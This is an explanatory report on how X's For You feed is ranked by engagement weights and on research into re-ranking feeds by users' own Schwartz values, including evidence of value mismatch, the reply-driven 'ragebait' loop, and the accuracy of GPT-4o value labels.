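# Ranking social media feeds by users' own values: designs, user controls, early evidence and the risk of echo chambers

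## How social media feeds are ranked and what ranking by values means

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, X or TikTok. On most large platforms, software selects and orders the posts separately for each person, mainly by predicting how likely that person is to like, reply to, share or linger over each one. This is called engagement ranking. Several research groups and a few platforms have built alternatives that change some step of this process to take more direction from the user. Some let people state what they value in life and move posts that express those values up the feed. Others let people change which topics count, describe the feed they want in a sentence, or switch to a different ranking.

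### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and rather crude search narrows the remaining posts, potentially billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Later steps can only show posts from this pool, which is called the inventory. A slower model then scores each candidate, and the software sorts them by score. Many platforms also re-rank the result, which means reordering the posts already selected, for instance so that one subject doesn't fill the screen.

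X publishes code for its default feed, called For You, and the description that X (2026) released in May follows these steps closely. Candidates are either recent posts by accounts the user follows or posts found by searching everybody's posts. For the search, a model turns the user's engagement history into a list of numbers, turns each post into another list, and retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post. Eleven of these actions show interest, such as a like, a reply, a repost or a pause to read. The other four are "not interested", mute, block and report. A signal is any piece of data that goes into a score, such as a past like or a muted word.

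The score itself is a weighted sum. With only three actions it would be:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(not interested) × P(not interested)

P is the predicted probability that this user takes the action, and w is a weight that the company chooses. X published its weights in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The weights given here come from two amateur, AI-assisted readings of the code. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists −43.2 for "not interested" in August.

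Suppose the candidates include a stranger's photo of a puppy and a stranger's post mocking the user's football club, and suppose the model makes these (invented) predictions:

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(not interested) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.043 = 0.107 |
| Mockery | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.086 = 0.234 |

The mocking post ranks first by a comfortable margin because of its predicted chance of a reply, although the user is less than half as likely to like it as the puppy post and twice as likely to reject it. A small change in the predicted chance of a rare action can reverse the order. If the chance of a "not interested" on the mocking post rose from 0.002 to 0.006, its score would drop to 0.061 and the puppy post would rank first.

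The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done. The weight on a report is −234, which JOPR explains is so large only because the predicted probability of a report is tiny. It does not mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as many people have said. The weights also change often, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted of an earlier release. By Mick's reading, the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 a few months later, but a like then had a weight of 0.708, so the penalty had shrunk a little relative to a like.

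Companies also use engagement to choose the formula. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues explain in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that platforms test each change on a sample of users and track measures such as daily active users and sessions per day. Facebook once tried ranking posts lower if its users had judged them "bad for the world", but cancelled the change because people then used Facebook less.

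### Why position matters

The order of a feed matters because people don't read everything in it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how a post's position affects whether people choose to read it. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read more about. Different participants saw the same ten posts rotated to different starting points, so a given post appeared at different ranks with nearly the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to ranks six to ten cut its odds of selection by about 40%. In terms of probability, a post that a third of people would pick at the top would be picked by about 23% at those lower ranks. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices, and position did not change how relevant, trustworthy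 or well made they thought a post was.

The effect of a post's position is probably larger in ordinary use than in a screenshot of ten posts, because real feeds run to hundreds of posts and most people stop early. The effect also reinforces itself, because the system bases its next predictions on past clicks, including those a post got partly because of its position.

### What people do and what they say they want

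Economists distinguish revealed preference, inferred from what people choose, from stated preference, which is what people say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preference. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that is "thought to correlate with value" to users, the platform or others, but they stress that this correlation can be weak. People act on impulse, on poor information, or on low expectations of what is available. Even a simple measure such as time spent on a post can mislead, because if older users read more slowly, the system will overrate their satisfaction.

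The gap between what people value and what they engage with is wider for emotional posts. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which Americans valued positive emotions over negative ones and mostly posted positive content, yet were more likely to share posts full of anger, disgust or fear. They suggest that such posts draw attention because they violate the reader's values. Replies can have a similar effect, since a reply raises the weighted sum for similar posts even when the user wrote it to object. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study of the mismatch between X's feed and its users' stated values by writing that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces his post, and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off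 Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) also covers the study.

Stated preferences also have problems. People give answers that make them look good, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a user with an eating disorder expressly asks for dieting videos. Neither the user's clicks nor the request settles whether a platform should refuse.

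Platforms already combine engagement data with survey answers. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube surveys people about past recommendations. Few users answer these surveys, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered and use the predictions as another ranking signal. Engagement is therefore the main signal in systems described as "engagement ranking", but seldom the only one.

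### Building values into the ranking

Two papers developed the proposal to build values directly into ranking. The 2022 paper by Stray and colleagues had twenty-one authors, from universities, Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC among others. They defined values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", listed values for recommender systems, from privacy and safety to tradition, and refined the list with about forty members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body of companies and civil society groups. They argued that designers must say what a good feed would contain, because a rule against bad posts does not determine how to order the rest.

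A year later Bernstein and colleagues argued that feeds already embed values, chiefly personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation, and that engineers could embed others on purpose. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Find a concept that social scientists have already learned to measure.
2. Turn the questionnaire or coding manual into instructions for an AI model.
3. Check the model's ratings against those of human annotators.
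4. Add the ratings to the ranking formula.

In one example, researchers turned survey questions about support for partisan violence into a prompt for a language model to rate a post from 1 to 3.

Bernstein and colleagues had societal values in mind, such as a healthy democracy, and they acknowledged the question of who would choose them. Letting each user choose is one answer, but it changes the goal. A feed that serves a user's own values may not help democracy, and could harm it if those values are undemocratic.

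To manage conflicts between values, they pointed to the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz's theory of basic human values began in 1992 with ten broad motivations that people in many cultures recognise. A refined version from 2012 divides them into nineteen, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought; independent action; stimulation; hedonism (pleasure) |
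| Self-enhancement | Achievement; power over people; power through resources; face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; conformity to other people's expectations; humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for those close to one; being dependable to them; concern for everyone's welfare; protecting nature; tolerance |

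Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation and tend to go together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Hedonism, face and humility each sit on the border between two groups. A person can hold two opposing values, but people who rank one high usually rank the other lower, and acting on one often means partly compromising the other.

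Everyday posts express these values without naming them. Photos of volunteers clearing rubbish from a riverbank express protection of nature and concern for others. Someone announcing a promotion next to a new car expresses achievement and power through resources, which sit across the circle from the volunteers' values. A neighbour asking for more police patrols after two burglaries expresses security, and a friend who has quit a job to cross a continent by motorcycle expresses stimulation and independent action. Posts that express the same value can differ in tone. A furious post about the company that polluted the river also expresses protection of nature, so a feed rich in that value could be calm or angry.

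Ranking by values also differs from ranking by topic. Stray and colleagues point out that one post about football may invite friends to watch a match together while another just reports the score, and these posts serve different needs.

Value-matched ranking keeps the weighted sum and changes what goes into it:

score = Σ (value weight × how strongly the post expresses that value)

A value weight is a number for how much more or less of a value the user wants to see. If a user sets protection of nature at +1 and power through resources at −1, the post about the riverbank moves up the feed and the post about the new car moves down. A ranker that uses all nineteen values works the same way. It needs only the reader's weights and a judgement about each post, which can be the same for every reader, whereas engagement ranking has to predict what each reader will do.

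### Four kinds of control

Declaring values is the most abstract way for a user to control a feed. The user states priorities once, and software has to infer how they apply to thousands of posts on subjects the user never mentioned.

Adjusting signals or topics is more concrete, such as muting a word, pressing "not interested", or asking for less football. The effect is easier to foresee but still uncertain. Stray and colleagues ask whether "less football" covers political protests by athletes, and note that users often can't tell how large a change will be or how long it will last.

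A user can also describe a feed in ordinary words, such as "things happening near me this weekend, nothing about elections", and have a language model select and order the posts. A sentence can combine topic, place, tone and values, which sliders don't do well. But these requests can be ambiguous, because people describe what they want loosely and in metaphors.

Finally, a user can switch to a different ranking. The simplest is chronological order. A more ambitious option is middleware, an outside service that the user picks to rank the feed in place of the platform. Switching can replace the whole formula, and sometimes the inventory as well, but someone else has usually decided the details of the new ranking.

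All four face the same practical obstacle. Stray and colleagues report that most people leave recommender controls alone because they don't know the controls exist, find them hard to use or see no point in them. User satisfaction is also an unreliable measure of whether a control works. In one experiment they cite, users were happier with a system whose controls had random effects. In another, users could set how diverse their feed was, but the diversity they perceived was unrelated to the diversity they got. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a summary by Bernstein and colleagues of their own paper, notes that with middleware, somebody still has to choose the default because very few users change it.

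### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarization

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly see views or values they already hold. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that personalised ranking produces. Someone who follows only like-minded accounts and reads their posts in chronological order is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble, because the order isn't personalised.

In the standard account of a filter bubble, a user picks certain items, the system narrows what it offers in response, and the narrower selection shifts the user's tastes further in the same direction. Stray and colleagues found that several simulations with different assumptions reproduce this feedback loop, while evidence from real users was mixed. Value-matched ranking could in principle narrow a feed without any change in the user's tastes, because the user asks for more of certain values at the outset.

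Polarization is a separate concept and comes in two forms. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Researchers often measure it by asking for ratings from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. One form can change without the other, and neither follows automatically from what a feed contains. Stray and colleagues describe an American study in which people who were paid to leave social media for several weeks became slightly less polarized on issues. In a similar study in Bosnia and Herzegovina, two weeks away from social media increased a measure of hostility between ethnic groups. The result depended on how ethnically mixed people's offline circles were, which suggests that some of them had contact with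 other ethnic groups on the platform that they lacked offline.

"Narrow" is also ambiguous. A feed can be narrow in its topics, in the political leaning of its sources, or in the values its posts express, and it can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others. A feed that covers gardening, football, schools and tax policy has a wide range of topics, but its values are narrow if nearly every post laments the loss of old ways. A feed about caring for relatives with dementia has one topic and mostly one group of values, but may include posts from people of every party. Even for political sources, the answer depends on what is measured. In the research that Stray and colleagues review, social media users read a wider range of news sources than non-users did, but also more partisan ones.

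None of these kinds of narrowness shows in a single post's score. X deliberately keeps candidate posts from influencing one another's predictions, so the tenth lament about old ways gets the same prediction as it would if it were the first. Variety has to come from a later step that compares posts. X has such steps. In one of them, by JOPR's reading, a second post from the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. This spreads out authors, but it would not lower the scores of ten posts in which different people make the same lament.

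## How far X's feed departs from what users say they value

Engagement ranking would serve users' values fairly well, without asking about them, if people mostly engaged with posts that express what they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of this so far, compared the stated values of 715 American users with the values in the posts that X's ranking favoured. The two were mildly at odds for Democrats and close to unrelated for Republicans.

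### How the researchers measured amplification

The team recruited active users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample resembled the country. Participants answered a survey about Schwartz's nineteen values and installed a browser extension that saved their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The team then used a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. People often disagree about which values a post expresses (one reader might see security in a soldier's homecoming, while another sees caring), so the team built the model to allow for differences between raters.

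The researchers treated the Following feed as the pool of available posts. A value counts as amplified if posts expressing it were more likely than other posts from followed accounts to appear in For You, and as demoted if they were less likely. The researchers estimated this with a regression they had committed to in advance. Because many values appear together in the same posts, they first reduced the nineteen values to four composite scores, which kept about 90% of the variation, and then worked back to a coefficient for each value.

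Measuring amplification against the inventory separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. But the measure leaves out posts from accounts users don't follow, which can make up most of the For You feed. According to *Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026), Twitter said in 2023 that about half the feed came from followed accounts, while the researcher Jonathan Stray counted only 16% in one feed in early 2026. The study therefore shows how X ranked posts from accounts people chose to follow, but the most infuriating material may come from accounts they didn't.

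### Tradition and security up, caring down

Of Schwartz's four groups of values, X amplified conservation the most (coefficient 0.133) and openness to change a little (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence (−0.054). Among individual values, it most amplified conformity to rules, societal security and tradition, and it demoted caring, dependability, concern for everyone's welfare and protecting nature. So if a user followed both a neighbour who called for more police patrols and a friend who posted photos of a riverbank clean-up, the neighbour's post was more likely to appear in For You, other things being equal.

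Grouping the values more coarsely hides most of this. When the researchers divided them into individualist and collectivist halves, the individualist half scored 0.023 and the collectivist half 0.002. The collectivist score is near zero because that half contains both conservation, which X amplified most, and self-transcendence, which X demoted most.

How common a value is in a feed is different from how much the ranking amplified it. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), who write in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* that engagement-ranked feeds put disproportionate emphasis on "enjoyment and novelty". Suppose the accounts somebody follows publish 1,000 posts, of which 400 express pleasure and 50 express tradition. X picks 100 for the feed, including 38 about pleasure and 10 about tradition. Pleasure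 is almost four times as common as tradition in the feed, yet the ranking has doubled tradition's share, from 5% to 10%, and slightly cut pleasure's, from 40% to 38%. Each value's share of the feed describes what X users see all day, but amplification measures what the ranking is responsible for.

### Whose values the feed favoured

Epstein and colleagues ranked each person's nineteen values by importance and correlated that ranking with several others, such as the order in which X amplified the values. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

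Users' values matched the posts of the accounts they followed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. With the values that X amplified, the average correlation was −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). The other results differ by party:

| Users' values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
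| Posts X amplified (replication) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A correlation of −0.15 is weak. For a single person with nineteen values, it would be indistinguishable from chance, and only the average over hundreds of people is clearly below zero. It also doesn't mean that For You went against users' values overall. The ranking started from an inventory that leaned toward those values, so posts from followed accounts could still have leaned that way in For You, just less than in Following.

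The preregistered replication again found a difference between the parties, but the Republican figure changed from negative to positive, so I'd treat the Republican result as roughly zero. An article by three of the researchers, which Stuff reprinted from The Conversation, says that the amplified content is "more than four times more misaligned" for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio doesn't mean much when the Republican figure it divides by is close to zero.

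Participants also said which values they thought X amplified, and members of both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did. Democrats were more sceptical, and they were right to be. If most people underestimate the mismatch, user complaints are a poor way to detect it.

The party gap could arise without personalisation. From the paper's description of its method, each value seems to have one amplification coefficient, estimated from all users' feeds together. If X favoured tradition and security equally for everyone, and Democrats rank those values lower than Republicans do, the gap would still appear. The correlations don't show that X tailored feeds to show individual Democrats more of what would bother them.

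### The reply loop

The researchers do propose a personalised mechanism, though. People follow accounts that share their values and mostly like and repost content that fits those values, but their replies more often go to posts that clash with them. Because X gives replies so much weight, a user who argues with a post is shown more posts like it, argues with some of those, and is then shown still more. The researchers suggest that Democrats are more prone to this because more of the widely shared content on X expresses values that Republicans hold.

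The start of this chain is observed. The correlation with followed accounts rests on the whole sample, and the likes and reposts clearly point the same way. (This is why the summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, goes too far. It fits Democrats' replies and nothing else in the table.)

There is much less evidence on replies. The extension logged 31,536 views of posts by 1,023 participants, but only 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable value ratings, and these came from 149 people. Replies were 6.8% of engagement. If that is a share of the 961, the finding is based on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. With so few replies, the true correlation could easily be zero, even though the measured one was −0.070. The finding that replies fit people's values less well than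 likes and reposts do seems more secure.

Epstein and colleagues take the weight on replies from code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. As a rough estimate, if 6.8% of interactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies contribute 0.068 × 27 ≈ 1.8 to an average score and likes about 0.9, so replies have twice the influence despite being much rarer. At the ten-to-one ratio in the code of August 2026, replies would contribute about 0.7, less than likes. The loop could therefore be strong or weak depending on the ratio, which may have been different again in autumn 2024.

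The researchers did not observe the loop itself. They collected each feed before recording engagement over the next 24 hours, so the replies they recorded can't have shaped those feeds and only stand in for earlier habits. People may also have replied to clashing posts because X showed them so many. The researchers write that the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. The article in Stuff goes further and calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun". Ziv Epstein, the first author, was more cautious with 404 Media, suggesting that the party gap may exist because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats react differently to posts they dislike.

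X could tell these explanations apart by lowering the weight on replies for a random half of users and seeing whether clashing posts become rarer in their feeds. Outside researchers can't change that weight, but they can randomise which feed people use, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did with X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. That kind of experiment shows how the ranking as a whole affects people, but it can't isolate the effect of the weight on replies.

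### X's reply

X has not formally responded to the study, but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely conceded the mechanism in a post the day after publication. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that make people angry enough to respond. Bier had access to data the researchers lacked, so his account supports the step they had to infer. But he also wrote that the problem was over. The month before, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

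Bier had announced the change on 13 July 2026 as a "small tweak" to show people's posts to more of their mutuals, the accounts they follow that follow them back. In the announcement, reproduced in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he complained that strangers had made the reply section feel like a battleground.

The published code shows a smaller boost than fifteenfold. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when the post comes from a mutual, raising it to 20, four times the normal weight. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), another blogger's reading of the code, gives the same numbers. The bonus applies only to original posts, and it does little for a mutual's post that the user is unlikely to answer.

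In the invented example from the previous section, a stranger's puppy photo scored 0.107 and ranked below a stranger's mocking post, which scored 0.234. If a mutual posted the photo instead, its reply term would rise from 0.10 to 0.40 and its score to 0.407, putting it first. The mocking post would still score 0.234, including its credit for being likely to provoke a reply. The bonus for mutuals would make little difference to a user who has few of them, and it also applies to mutuals who post infuriating things.

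So the change could plausibly reduce ragebait, but the only evidence for the size of the reduction is Bier's post, which didn't say how X defines ragebait or how it measured the drop. Bier also isn't a neutral source. He had stepped back from leading product on 5 August but remained an adviser to the company, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026).

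The outside evidence is anecdotal. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports that followed accounts made up 37% of the first 300 items in its author's feed after the change, up from 27% in April, and quotes several users who suddenly saw almost only mutuals' posts. This suggests that X changed who appears in the feed, but is little evidence of how angry the posts are. Engadget's reporter saw no such improvement.

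Bier and the researchers could both be right, since the study describes the feed of autumn 2024. Repeating the study now would help only if it also covered posts by strangers, because the July change was meant to push those down.

### Does behaviour show what people really want?

Treating the mismatch between stated values and amplified posts as a fault in the feed assumes that the survey measures users' values accurately. It may not, because people can easily say they value caring, and their behavior outside the survey may be a better guide.

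In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared what young Americans who get news from social media engage with and what they say they want to see. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from poor sources, such as conspiracy pages and hyper-partisan outlets, and half from better ones, such as fact-checkers and science magazines. Participants then saw eight new posts with the same mix of sources and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from the better sources, but did not engage with such posts significantly more.

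Kim and colleagues' study can't show how common the gap is between what people engage with and what they want to see. The researchers wanted to interview people who had this gap, so they screened out anyone who didn't and analyzed only the 20 people who remained. They also told participants to react instinctively, with a timer running, which probably widened the gap.

The interviews are more informative. Each participant picked one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built that person an ideal feed from 15 posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly shuffled feeds did. They had trustworthy sources near the top and mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. But people may choose worthier reading for somebody else than for themselves. Four of the 20 participants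 also built feeds that resembled an engagement ranking, two of them deliberately. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust, which is a problem for any system that relies on users to turn their values into choices.

The objection has some force against this study, because handing out imaginary coins takes as little commitment as ticking a box. It is weaker against the data from X, where following, liking and reposting fit people's stated values but replying does not. Someone who wants to rank by behaviour still has to decide which kinds count most, as X does when it sets its weights. Even likes can mislead, as a participant in Kim's study found after liking one conspiracy post and, by their account, being shown many more.

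Other experiments suggest that the two kinds of preference predict different things. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that Twitter's engagement ranking kept people on the site for longer, although users only slightly preferred its selection to a chronological one. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Enjoyment matters too, so this result only partly favors stated preferences. Still, it is hard to argue that clicks reveal what people want from a service if following those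 clicks makes them less inclined to come back.

A stronger version of the objection, I think, is that Schwartz's survey measures what matters to people in life, which may not be what they want from X. A nurse who values caring above everything else might open the app after a long shift to read about football and watch politicians insult each other. Her feed would score as misaligned with her values, but she might be happy with it.

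## Ranking a feed by nineteen basic human values

The nurse could decide this herself if X let her choose which values her feed should contain. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a ranker that gives users this choice and tested it in 2025 on posts from participants' own X feeds. A language model labels each post with the values it expresses, the user sets weights to raise or lower particular values, and a formula uses the labels and weights to rank the posts.

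### How a post gets its labels

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, labels the posts. It receives each post's text, any images, and the title and description of any link. The prompt also defines each of Schwartz's nineteen values and includes two posts that the researchers labelled by hand. For every value, the model returns a whole number from 0 to 6, where 1 means the post reflects the value a little and 6 means it does so strongly. The researchers request all nineteen numbers at once because the values in Schwartz's theory are not independent.

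One of the two hand-labelled posts is a war-zone report about people, including a child, who were shot while carrying white flags. The researchers gave it 6 for caring, 5 for concern for everyone's welfare and 3 for tolerance. They gave it 0 for every other value, including personal security and conformity to rules, although it describes people in mortal danger and a possible war crime. So someone who raises the setting for caring, hoping for a gentler feed, may get more posts like this one.

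Most of GPT-4o's labels are sensible, but some are odd. A post by a former Amazon vice-president about how his managers got him promoted and paid more scored 6 for achievement and 5 for independent action, but 0 for wealth. A post accusing an Olympic swimmer of doping scored 2 for avoiding upsetting other people, which is hard to defend. The researchers ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary somewhat between runs, so a second run might correct an odd label or introduce another.

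### How well the labels match people's judgements

To check the labels, the team used a dataset described in *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). Its posts came from the For You and Following feeds of 281 American X users. Another 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, producing 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. Raters first practised on four invented posts and had to pass a short test. For each real post, they started with Schwartz's broad groups of values, then rated individual values only within the groups they thought the post expressed.

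Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the average human rating on posts that at least four people had rated. The model was off by 0.95 points on average, while a single human rater was off by 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. The model did worse than a single rater on only three values (stimulation, achievement and personal security), and never by more than 0.17 points, according to the paper's table.

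The comparison of errors is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels are good enough to rank a feed. Most posts don't express most values, so a labeller can get a small error by giving low numbers to everything. A labeller that answered 0 every time would be off by exactly the average human rating. Epstein and colleagues used GPT-4o for a rough first screening to find posts likely to express each value. Their figures put the average human rating at about 0.7 for values the screening had not flagged in a post and about 1.6 for values it had. If it flagged two or three of the nineteen values in a typical post, the all-zero labeller would be off by a little over 0.8, which is less than GPT-4o's 0.95, even though nobody could rank a feed with all-zero labels.

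A more demanding test is whether two raters put the nineteen values in the same order for a given post. Epstein and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, averaged over posts:

| A person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on human ratings | 0.294 |
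| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

All these correlations are low, partly because of the measure. If two raters each find one faint value in a post and pick different ones, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that seventeen values are absent. The numbers are more useful for comparison with one another, and they show that the unmodified GPT-4o did slightly worse than a stranger would at predicting which values a reader sees in a post. The re-ranker may do better than 0.165 because its prompt includes two worked examples, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report only its errors, not its correlations.

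Raters disagree about which values a post expresses, for reasons that more training would not remove. When a post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher, one rater thought it was about gratitude to people who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and both kinds of security, raters' own attachment to a value predicted whether they found it in posts, which suggests that people project their values onto what they read. A single label can therefore only approximate how different readers see a post.

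The last row of the table shows one remedy. The researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts and picked the 25 judgements that best captured how people differ, such as how much a post about "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure. A new user answers these 25 questions, and a statistical model adjusts the fine-tuned labels to fit that user. The gain over fine-tuning alone is modest, and the re-ranker used neither fine-tuning nor this adjustment.

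Errors in a consistent direction bias a ranking, whereas random errors mostly make it less precise. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested for such bias by asking language models to pick the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, using Schwartz's older list of ten. Across the twenty models with usable answers, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and the right value was among the top three 89% of the time. The models recognised universalism, which covers the welfare of all people and of nature, in fewer than half of the texts that expressed it. They often chose benevolence, which is care for people close to one, instead, and rarely made the opposite mistake. They also missed tradition in about four out of ten texts that expressed it. Overall, they overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation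 by 3.

The models varied widely. The best reached 86%, while some put most texts about one value under a neighbouring value. Choosing one value from a list of names is also a different task from rating all nineteen with definitions, so these figures don't transfer to GPT-4o. But if GPT-4o has the same tilt, a user who gives more weight to concern for everyone's welfare would miss some posts demanding equal rights, and a user who gives more weight to tradition would get fewer traditional posts than the pool contains.

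Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, name the re-ranker as a system exposed to a related problem. A model can label single sentences fairly well and still get the totals badly wrong. In their test on news articles and party manifestos, labels from Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, put the total number of value mentions off by 54% to 86%. This may not matter when ranking by one value, because inflating every post's score equally leaves the order unchanged. It does matter when ranking by several values. If the model tends to score pleasure high and tradition low, setting both sliders to the same level will not give the two values equal influence on the ranking.

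### What a zero covers

The scale has no negative numbers, so a post that ridicules people who keep old customs gets 0 for tradition, the same score as a post that has nothing to do with tradition, like a complaint about parking.

No slider lets users avoid attacks on something they value. If a user sets tradition to +1, posts that celebrate it rise, but posts that ridicule it still score 0, like the parking complaint, and drop out of view only if enough other posts score higher. If a user who is tired of the whole subject sets tradition to −1, posts that celebrate it sink and posts that ridicule it stay at 0, so whatever the user still sees about tradition is hostile to it.

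The system averages the labels over all the posts in a conversation, so a sneering reply that would score 0 for caring by itself gets 3 if it answers a post that scored 6. A user who raises the weight on caring could therefore see that reply move up the feed too.

The wording of the question also matters. Under the re-ranker's prompt, a post reflects a value only if it supports that value, but under the prompt for the first screening of the dataset, opposing the value also counted. People answering the 25 calibration questions rate how far a post "reflects" a value, which they could read as including opposition or not.

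Other researchers distinguish between not expressing a value and opposing it. *Value Faces* (2026), which infers people's values from their conversations, rates each value from 1 (the person shows its inverse) to 5 (the person shows it strongly), with a separate code for no evidence. In a pilot without that code, the models gave low ratings to values that nobody had discussed. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a scale from "contradicted" through "absent" to increasing degrees of importance.

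A re-ranker could borrow the idea by labelling posts from −6 to 6. For the user who sets tradition to +1, a post ridiculing tradition would score −6 and sink. But for the user who sets it to −1, the same post would score (−1) × (−6) = 6 and go to the top of the feed, so someone who asked for less tradition would see attacks on it. The single 0 avoids this second problem. Labelling support and opposition separately would solve both problems, but would require 38 sliders instead of 19.

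### From labels to an order

The weights can come from a questionnaire or from sliders that the user sets directly. The questionnaire is a standard one in Schwartz's tradition, with 57 items, three for each value. There are nineteen sliders, each running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with a definition beside it. Some values also get plainer names, with "dominance" shown as "power" and "interpersonal conformity" as "respect".

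The score of a post is the weighted sum of its labels, or in mathematical notation the dot product w · v. Take a user who sets tradition at 1, personal security at 0.25 and hedonism at −0.5, and leaves everything else at 0. With three invented posts, the sums are:

| Post | Tradition | Personal security | Hedonism | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours revive the village's old night watch | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 |
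| A family's long and boozy feast-day lunch | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 + 0 − 2 = 1 |
| A review of front-door locks | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 + 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |

The night watch post ranks first, the locks post second and the lunch post third. The lunch post expresses tradition, the value this user wants most, more strongly than the other two, but it loses two points for hedonism. If the user had left hedonism at 0, the lunch post would have scored 3 and tied with the night watch post.

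When posts tie, the system keeps them in X's engagement-based order. Ties are common. With a single value at 1 and the rest at 0, there are only seven possible scores for a pool of about 270 posts, and for any given value most posts score 0. A user who raises a rare value sees the few posts that express it, followed by everything else as X ranked it. A user who only lowers values gets X's ranking with certain posts moved to the bottom, because no post can score above 0.

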